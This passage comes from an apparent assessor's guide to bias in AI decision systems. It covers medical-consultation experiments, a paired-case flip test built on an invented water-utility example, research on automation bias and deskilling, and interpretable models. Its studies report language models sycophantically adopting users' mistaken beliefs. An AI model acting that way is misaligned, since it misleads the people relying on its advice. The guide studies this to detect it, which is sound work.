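Newer models are less prone to some biases but not to others. Omission bias is weaker in larger models, and irrelevant numbers have little effect on recent models when they can already answer the question. Jhang also found no confirmed preference for the status quo or a preset default. Sycophancy looks more persistent. Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covers models up to September 2026, gave users more reasons for their initial leaning than against it, with no upward trend over time. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive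 Distortions*, a commentary on a wider set of social and cognitive biases, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that bias grows from one model generation to the next. The experiments here show neither a general rise nor a general fall, so an assessor should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Patients who name their own diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang tested how agreeing with the user can affect a medical decision. They used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o mini playing the patient. The neutral patient described the case fully, while the biased patient had the same facts but believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model being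 tested chose a final answer.

Zuo and colleagues also tried using two models: one talked to the patient, and a reasoning model, o1-mini, read the transcript and made the decision. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model talking to the patient | Same model decides, neutral patient | Same model decides, biased patient | o1-mini decides, neutral patient | o1-mini decides, biased patient |
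|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

When the same model did both jobs, the biased patient lowered its score by 7 to 39 percentage points. Exam-style testing would not have revealed this drop, because the models scored about as well on single questions as with the neutral patient.

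Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's mistaken belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected by chance, as each case had three wrong answers. That baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and a model might choose that answer even if the patient hadn't suggested it. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the patient's belief influenced the answers.

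Simple remedies did little. Reducing the randomness of the models' output did not help and made the weakest models worse. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them that the patient might be biased changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Asking them to separate objective from subjective information made four of the six models worse.

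The two-model arrangement raised accuracy with the biased patient by 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o. Part of this gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since accuracy rose with the neutral patient too. Under the arrangement, accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with the biased patient than with the neutral one. For GPT-4o, this gap grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points. When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, the gap was only about 2 points, so the first model's conversation probably carried some of the bias into the transcript.

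The models that talked to patients were all 2024 versions, and the patient was an extreme case who never wavered and used medical terms. Zuo and colleagues accept that real patients would probably do less damage. They also warn that if developers train on patient feedback, patients with mistaken beliefs may reward the model for confirming those beliefs.

### The paired-case test

An assessor can look for these effects without access to the model's code or training data. The assessor submits each case twice, changing one detail that should not matter, and counts how often the decision changes.

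1. Choose cases whose outcome is known, including borderline ones, where the system gives different answers if asked repeatedly. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the user's opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 26 percentage points overall but by 92 on its ten most borderline stories.
2. Write the change, such as an irrelevant number, a different wording or a different order of facts. Ask someone who knows the work to confirm beforehand that it should make no difference.
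3. Run the original case twice and the changed case once, each in a fresh session. The second run of the original shows how often the answer flips by chance.
4. Keep the purpose of the test out of the prompt.
5. Count flips in each direction, and count refusals and unusable answers separately. The model's stated reasons are no substitute for counting, because they may not mention what moved it.
6. Compare the flips with the known outcomes, since a flip can also correct a mistake.

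It is better to word each change in several ways, because with only one wording an assessor could mistake a reaction to a label for a framing effect. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Preparing good cases takes expert time. The health study *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used 415 items with controlled changes. Physicians screened the 304 that came from a public collection, and three clinicians wrote the other 111.

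Suppose the utility adds a language model that reads each pump's sensor summary and maintenance notes and recommends "shut down" or "continue". The assessor first runs the model on 200 past cases, and it recommends shutting down 40 pumps and leaving 160 running. The assessor then adds the line "The previous pump on the list had a risk score of 5 out of 100". The numbers are again invented.

| Change from the first run | Same case again | With the irrelevant number |
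|---|---|---|
| "Shut down" became "continue" (out of 40) | 2 | 14 |
| "Continue" became "shut down" (out of 160) | 2 | 2 |
| All flips (out of 200) | 4 | 16 |

The model dropped 14 of its 40 warnings (35%), although the overall flip rate is only 8%, compared with 2% by chance. If the added line had no effect, flips in the two directions (dropping a warning or adding one) would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about four times in 1,000.

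The assessor then looks up what happened to the pumps. Of the 14 that lost their warning, nine were failing and five were sound. Of the two that gained a warning, one was failing and one was sound. The irrelevant line caused ten errors and corrected six, so accuracy fell by only two percentage points. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such a small drop, even though nine failing pumps would have stayed in service. The assessor should also try a high number, which might produce false alarms.

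Testing for agreement with the user takes more care, because an opinion can be evidence. If an engineer writes "I heard grinding and I think the bearing has gone", the model should take that into account. The test should therefore use an opinion from somebody who has not seen the pump. Jhang's design suggests also attributing the same number or opinion once to a reliable source and once to a worthless one. A good system should respond differently in each case.

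The test also works on models that don't use language. The assessor could change "harbour" to "hill" in a pump's record and leave every sensor reading alone. A large change in the estimated risk would reveal what the model learned from the inspectors' habits. It would not prove an error, because salt air might wear out harbour pumps faster. The utility would still need its random inspections to find out whether it does.

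Finding no flips in a small number of cases is weak reassurance. Bose recorded no instance of one bias in 120 trials, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3.1%. The test also leaves out the operator, who may catch a bad recommendation or make the same mistake.

### Whether "cognitive bias" is the right term

Some researchers object to using the term "cognitive bias" for a machine because it refers to human judgement. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of the same underlying process. Bose adds that repeating a number may not be an error. If a model has to estimate an invented quantity and the prompt contains a single figure, that figure is the only information available, and using it is arguably rational. The term also fits poorly with Kraishan's reversed framing effect, because an assessor who looked only for the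 human pattern would conclude that wording had no effect.

Dentella and colleagues accept that models inherit these patterns from human language, but they dispute the assumption that removing them makes a model neutral or a better decision maker. A physician, for instance, may have good reasons to describe a treatment in positive terms. Deciding what the corrected answer should be also requires a value judgement. This point is fair for moral advice but weaker for decisions about a pump, where the utility can check whether the bearing failed.

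Kraishan avoids most of the dispute by defining bias as sensitivity to a feature that is irrelevant to the choice, which is what the paired-case test measures. If 14 warnings disappear because of another pump's score, the system's advice depends on a factor that the utility's engineers had ruled out, whether or not anyone calls that bias. The flips alone do not show why the advice changed or which of the two answers was right.

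The right remedy still depends on the cause. If the model relied on the number because it had little else to go on, the utility could give it the pump's full history. If the model tends to agree with users, the utility could withhold the engineer's opinion until the model has answered. The utility would need to test either remedy on the model it uses, because the effect can differ between models. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120B.

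## Finding where operators will misjudge the system's advice

Operators at the invented utility receive 100 wrong recommendations a month and can miss the errors for several reasons. An assessor needs to know which reasons apply, because an operator who never checks the gauges needs a different remedy from one who checks them and then accepts the system's recommendation anyway.

### Why watching a good system is hard

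The problem is older than AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants where designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could. The operators were left to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in.

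This failure to check a system that has worked well for a long time is called complacency, and it is closely related to automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, notes that researchers disagree about whether the two are separate, and treats them as one. Separating them still helps an assessor, because the system's records may show that a complacent operator never opened the vibration chart, while an operator with automation bias opens it and confirms the recommendation anyway.

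At the utility, complacency is most likely with "continue", because an operator may confirm dozens of correct recommendations before reaching a failing pump.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, this check is of little use.

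Her argument is weaker where the operator has evidence that the computer lacks, such as the sound of a grinding pump.

### Following wrong advice

The best-known measurements of automation bias come from studies of radiologists reading breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard classification for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

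| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced radiologists five or six. These figures give only an upper limit on overreliance, about 80% for the inexperienced radiologists, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still pick another wrong one.

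The experiment also included no readings without advice, so it cannot separate the effect of right suggestions from the effect of wrong ones. The 60-point gap in the table combines the two. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI had left these cancers unmarked, so readers had no explicit wrong answer to dispute.

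Readers did better on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, clearing them 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. Both changes mean that readers judged fewer cases suspicious in the second round, so some of the lost cancers may reflect a general reluctance to raise the alarm. The design cannot rule this out because the AI round always came second.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. For the missed cancers, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses the eye-tracking data to explain the lost detections. But a drop of about 6% in the fixation rate seems small beside the loss of almost half the detections. Readers may often have looked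 at a cancer and dismissed it, which would be automation bias more than complacency.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Experience seems to protect people better against the first. In Dratsch's experiment, according to Romeo and Conti, inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission than the two more experienced groups, but errors of omission were similar in all three. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. If the same holds for pumps, the utility's experienced operators will catch many of the 80 needless shutdowns, but their experience may help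 less with the 20 failing pumps marked "continue".

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Training people about AI is one possible protection against misjudging its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

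The physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group must have scored about 62% on the other three, about 23 points below the first group. Participants did not have to use the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

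The training in the trial may still have helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that there was no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done worse still. There was also no group without AI, so the trial does not show whether physicians given flawed advice did better or worse than they would have done alone. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice pushed accuracy below its unaided level, while correct advice raised it substantially. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training.

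### From the laboratory to the workplace

All three main experiments used far more wrong advice than would be acceptable in most workplaces. The share was 30% in Dratsch's main set, 47% in Taib's and 50% for Qazi's second group, compared with 10% at the utility. The experiments had few participants, and no patient suffered from a wrong answer. Sánchez concludes that the two mammography experiments show that readers are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

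The utility's operators will see fewer wrong recommendations than the radiologists in Dratsch's study did, but they might accept a larger share of them, so the real effect is not necessarily smaller. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, and an earlier review cited by Romeo and Conti found that people trust more accurate systems more.

Field evidence is more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Any automation bias among the radiologists did not cancel this benefit. But these totals do not show how many cancers the AI missed that a radiologist working without it would have found.

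Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias directly. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, and about a third of the patients did not use the chatbot. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. They found no significant difference between the two groups in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments. They call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

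That conclusion goes somewhat too far. If the chatbot was usually right, specialists who copied it would have written much the same notes as those who ignored it. The comparison did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for overreliance, and many notes were blank. The chatbot probably had some influence, since 72 of the 111 specialists called it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature.

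In the trial, specialists read the report on the patient's phone because the researchers wanted to prevent anyone from pasting it into the notes. The result may reflect that arrangement more than the effect of chatbots in general, and a hospital that put the same report into an editable record could see a different result.

### Anchoring on the first answer

People, like models, are subject to anchoring, and an operator's anchor is often the system's own recommendation. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Agudo and colleagues in which people judged a defendant's guilt with help from an AI. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

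Operators can still misjudge the system's advice when they decide before seeing it. Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders with radiologists and cardiologists. Some of those who judged first clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed, they could come to trust it too much later. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, but it also made people more likely to follow wrong answers. The better order therefore depends partly on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

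A second kind of anchoring builds up over days or weeks. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Two operators with the same training could therefore treat the same recommendation differently because of what they saw the system do in their first week.

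People can misjudge advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Klingbeil and colleagues, however, found that people in a financial game relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI, even when it contradicted other information they had. An assessor should not assume that replacing the system with a senior colleague would solve the problem.

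### Advice that fits what people already believe

In some experiments, people followed the system's advice when it agreed with what they already believed, rather than deferring to it in general. This is confirmation bias, which researchers call selective adherence when the belief is a stereotype about a group.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, on decisions about renewing teachers' contracts in the Netherlands. They found no general tendency to follow the algorithm. But when a teacher had a low score, participants were more inclined to end the contract if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. People also favoured recommendations that matched their own judgement in studies by Selten and colleagues, with 124 police officers, and by Bashkirova and Krpan, with 114 participants judging mental health cases.

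These studies are the main challenge to the idea that automation bias is a distinct phenomenon. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why the radiologists in Gaube's study followed the AI's advice even though they rated it as lower in quality. Both biases probably occur, since people who already have a firm opinion look for support for it, while others accept the system's advice.

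Selective adherence is easy to miss because the overall figures can look good. Suppose the utility's 180 "shut down" recommendations are split equally between the harbour and the hill, and 50 of the 90 in each district are right. The operators remember the harbour flood, so they confirm 81 recommendations at the harbour and only 54 on the hill. Overall they confirm 75%, which suggests that they consider each recommendation before confirming it. But if they override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate within each district, they leave 5 failing pumps running at the harbour and 20 on the hill. Where the decisions concern people, the same pattern could amount to discrimination, even if the model treats every group alike.

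### Loss of skill

An operator who has stopped practising may no longer be able to tell when the advice is wrong. Bainbridge expected this because physical skills fade without use, people recall knowledge less easily if they rarely need it, and they build that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Years of watching a screen may therefore leave even an experienced operator inexperienced. Yet the system hands over control when something unusual has happened, which is when the operator needs more skill.

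Current knowledge of the process also matters. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. She also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

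The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compares procedures done without the AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

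The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patient mix could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The endoscopists may instead have grown used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that would be easier to reverse. Other evidence suggests that skills may not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. The question remains open, and a workplace can settle it for its own operators only by measuring how well they perform without the system.

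### Rejecting good advice

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for people's rejection of a system's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

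A system's first visible failure is especially damaging to trust. Nourani's experiment suggests that the timing of this failure matters especially to experts. They tolerated later errors if the system did well at first, but a bad start could leave them with lasting distrust.

New operators could easily form a bad first impression of the utility's system. Of its 180 monthly "shut down" recommendations, 80 are false alarms, so about one new operator in eleven would find that the first three were all false. Wrong "continue" recommendations are rarer, and operators may not discover them until the pump fails weeks later. An operator could easily become underreliant on "shut down" recommendations and overreliant on "continue" recommendations, and both habits leave failing pumps running.

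Rejected advice may also explain why access to GPT-4 helped physicians little in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

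How much people know about AI seems to affect how they judge its advice, but the relationship isn't linear. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 people an aeroplane identification task. Those with the least background knowledge of AI tended to reject its advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most had the best balance. A short course could conceivably move people from rejecting the advice to relying on it too much.

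Operators' stated trust in a system is a poor guide to how they will use its advice. The radiologists in Gaube's study expressed doubts about the AI but still followed its advice, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred the designs that helped them less.

### Conditions that raise the risk

The studies in Romeo and Conti's review had 19,774 participants in total and covered fields including medicine, defence, finance and public administration. They measured reliance in different ways, and often only one or two tested a given condition, so the review is more useful for identifying where operators may err than for predicting how often they will. Four conditions stand out.

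Heavy workload is one condition in which operators can misjudge the system's advice. In a small study that recorded brain activity, harder decisions increased people's mental workload and made them rely more on wrong advice. Accepting a recommendation saves effort, so a tired operator may accept it without much trust in the system.

Time pressure works in a similar way. Cao and colleagues varied how long 40 people could look at a problem before seeing the AI's answer and how long they had to decide afterwards. People stayed closer to the AI's answer when they had less time to decide, and trusted their own judgement more when they had more time before seeing it. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task than in one that involved estimating a count.

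The third condition is that the advice is hard to check. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates with an AI dashboard, and those who checked its recommendations thoroughly made more accurate decisions. People checked less when the dashboard combined everything into a single score, although their decisions did not get worse. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking could explain why AI has helped more with finding cancers than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis.

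Simple arithmetic can show whether operators have time to check the system's advice. Suppose the utility gives its operators 40 hours a month to check 1,000 recommendations, or 2.4 minutes each, and that inspecting a pump on site takes 20 minutes. If they did nothing else, they could inspect 120 pumps. With pumps chosen at random, they would find two or three of the 20 failing ones that the system had marked "continue".

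Inexperience is the fourth. Among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, Kücking and colleagues found that those with diagnostic skill and specific training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice, while those who expected more benefit from the AI were more likely to accept it. In a study of heart tracings, less experienced physicians were easily misled even when they felt sure.

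There is less evidence that high stakes or a sense of responsibility affects how well operators judge the system's advice. Romeo and Conti do not count high stakes as a significant influence, and people rely too much on algorithms even for trivial choices. In Kupfer's experiment, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more, although Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that feeling accountable can reduce automation bias. Explanations can help or harm, depending on their design and the task.

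### Questions to ask at the workplace

Pesapane observes that people notice when they are tired but not when they are deferring to a machine. An assessor should therefore study logs and watch a shift, using interviews only as a supplement.

1. How many recommendations does each operator handle in a shift, and how long does a proper check take?
2. What can the operator see, hear or measure that the system has not already used?
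3. Does the operator look at the case before or after seeing the recommendation?
4. What does the operator do when the system gives no warning, and who would notice if it stopped giving warnings?
5. When did an operator last override the system, and did anyone find out who was right?
6. Do operators accept the same recommendation more readily for some districts, or for some groups of people, than for others?
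7. Which failures of the system do operators still talk about, and did their decisions change afterwards?
8. When did each operator last do the task without the system, and how well did it go?

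## Choosing an explanation method for the operator

An operator can accept a recommendation, override it, investigate further, or justify the resulting decision to someone else. Each of these tasks requires different information. Before looking at explanation software, an assessor should find out which task the operator does most and how many minutes they have for it.

An operator who accepts most recommendations mainly needs to know how often similar ones have been right, but one who may override them also needs to know what the system has already taken into account. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that gives US judges a score predicting whether someone will be arrested after release. The score ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves,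 but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who assumes the score covers the seriousness of the crime will not consider it at all. An operator at the invented water utility could instead count a problem twice, by hearing a bearing grind and adding this to a score that already reflects the bearing's vibration.

An operator who has to justify a decision may need more than the system's reasons. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook on guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, lists six kinds of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Explanation methods mostly help with the rationale, the reasons for the outcome. A household that has lost its water may care more about who is responsible and how to get a review, which the utility has to answer from its own records.

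| What the operator must do | What they need to know | Methods to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | How often such recommendations are right | Stated confidence |
| Override | What the system counted, and how much | A model simple enough to read, or a breakdown of the score by input |
| Investigate | Where to look first | Similar past cases, a heat map for images, or a breakdown of the score |
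| Justify | Which facts settled the outcome | A rule, or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision |

### Models that people can read

A rule list is an interpretable model made up of if-then rules, which the computer checks in order until one applies. Rudin shows a list that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida arrest records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

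The algorithm chose the list, which resembles a rule of thumb, by minimising the share of misclassified training cases plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. If the utility trained such a model on 1,000 pumps, each extra rule would have to reduce the number of misclassified pumps by at least ten.

Finding the best rule list is hard because there are so many possible ones. CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data, but only because its designers had found ways to rule out most lists without trying them. The greater demand is usually on experts' time, since someone who knows pumps has to turn raw sensor data into a few meaningful inputs.

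Additive models give each feature, meaning each input such as a sensor reading, its own score and add the scores up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, uses the example of disease risk, where blood pressure and body mass index each contribute an amount that a reader can look up on a curve. The difficulty comes when features interact. Suppose a pump's risk score depends on two readings, with these invented figures:

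| | Temperature normal | Temperature high |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration normal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vibration high | 0.40 | 0.70 |

High vibration alone raises the score by 0.30 and high temperature alone by 0.10. Adding both to the starting score of 0.10 gives 0.50, but a pump with both scores 0.70. Models that predict probabilities usually add effects on the log-odds scale, where the same sum gives 0.60, still too low. An additive model can make up the difference with an extra term for the pair.

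Pairs make the model harder to read. Forty readings form 780 possible pairs, and each pair in the model needs its own contour plot. Koike found that the plots from standard software have contours too irregular for people to check against what they know about the subject. His alternative allows each pair only a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 such pairs, the model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs. But on bicycle rental data, where features interact strongly, it was much more accurate than those models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

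A readable rule can still be wrong. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes another additive model, warns that learned rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement, and that nobody should treat them as causal thresholds without consulting experts. A rule list trained on the utility's old inspection records might begin "if the pump is at the harbour". An engineer could at least see that rule and ask where it came from.

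Interpretable models suit operators who must combine the system's output with their own evidence, if the data consist of a manageable number of meaningful readings.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin argues that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful columns, once analysts have prepared the data properly. She calls it a myth that more complicated models are necessarily more accurate, though many developers assume they are.

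Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, which resembles the utility's task. The records included accounting data on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did, and the most accurate models in the end were simple.

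Rudin also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with the three rules from CORELS. Both have similar error rates on the Florida data, but the extra factors create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. But this comparison is weak evidence about learned black boxes, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

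Results from large comparisons on tabular data are mixed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets. Combining many different models gave the best results, but such combinations are about the hardest to explain. Linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, came near the bottom. *TabArena* assigns 1,000 rating points to a random forest with default settings, which averages many decision trees. The best version of the linear models scored 919, so it should still beat that random forest in about 39% of comparisons. On small datasets, models pretrained on other tables did best.

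Linear models are a weak baseline, however, because they cannot fit curved relationships. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven modern additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) is less favourable to the established interpretable models. It introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which outperformed them on nearly all the datasets tested, although logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions, matched it on one. The network matched the black-box models on two datasets and performed slightly worse than the best of them on another.

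Someone who has decided on a readable model still cannot tell in advance which kind to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built from boosted trees and methods that search for a formula were best at predicting a number. No method was consistently best at choosing between two classes, such as "shut down" and "continue", and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do best, so the utility would have to try several.

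Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Erickson and colleagues kept each dataset as it was and did not engineer new features. Rudin's claim is about what analysts achieve when they can read a model, fix the data and try again, so a leaderboard cannot refute it. But the New York project is a single case that Rudin worked on herself, and it does not show what a team with black-box models and equally careful data work would have achieved.

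The type of data also matters, because deep networks are far more accurate than simple models on images. Rudin replies that designers can build some interpretability into the network itself, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, reports that many techniques do this without losing accuracy. Such a network is still much harder to follow than three rules. Erickson and colleagues left out images, free text and time-dependent data, so their results may not apply to a pump's vibration history or maintenance notes.

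On present evidence, a well-built readable model often loses little or no accuracy compared with a black box on tabular data, but there are enough exceptions that the utility should measure the loss on its own pumps. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and an assessor can already ask a supplier for that figure. Suppose the readable model gives the right result for 890 pumps a month and the black box for 900. If all errors are equally serious, the utility should still prefer the readable model if operators using it correct more than ten more errors a month than they would with the black box, after subtracting any errors they introduce.

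### Dividing the score between the readings

If the utility keeps a black box, it can use feature attribution, a post-hoc method that divides the score among the features. The two best-known versions are LIME and Shapley values.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model's behaviour around one case. The software creates many altered copies of the case and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and reports the weight of each feature.

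LIME's explanation depends on how much weight it is set to give distant copies. For the pump with both readings high, weighting all four combinations in the table equally would give vibration 0.40 and temperature 0.20. Ignoring the most distant combination, in which both readings are normal, would give 0.50 and 0.30. This second explanation matches the model exactly for the other three combinations but implies a risk of −0.10 for a normal pump, which is impossible.

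Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a model, the members are the features and the winnings are the difference between this case's score and a baseline, here the score of 0.10 for a pump with normal readings. The method switches the readings from normal to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch adds. Since the result depends on the order, it averages over every possible order. With two readings there are only two:

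| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
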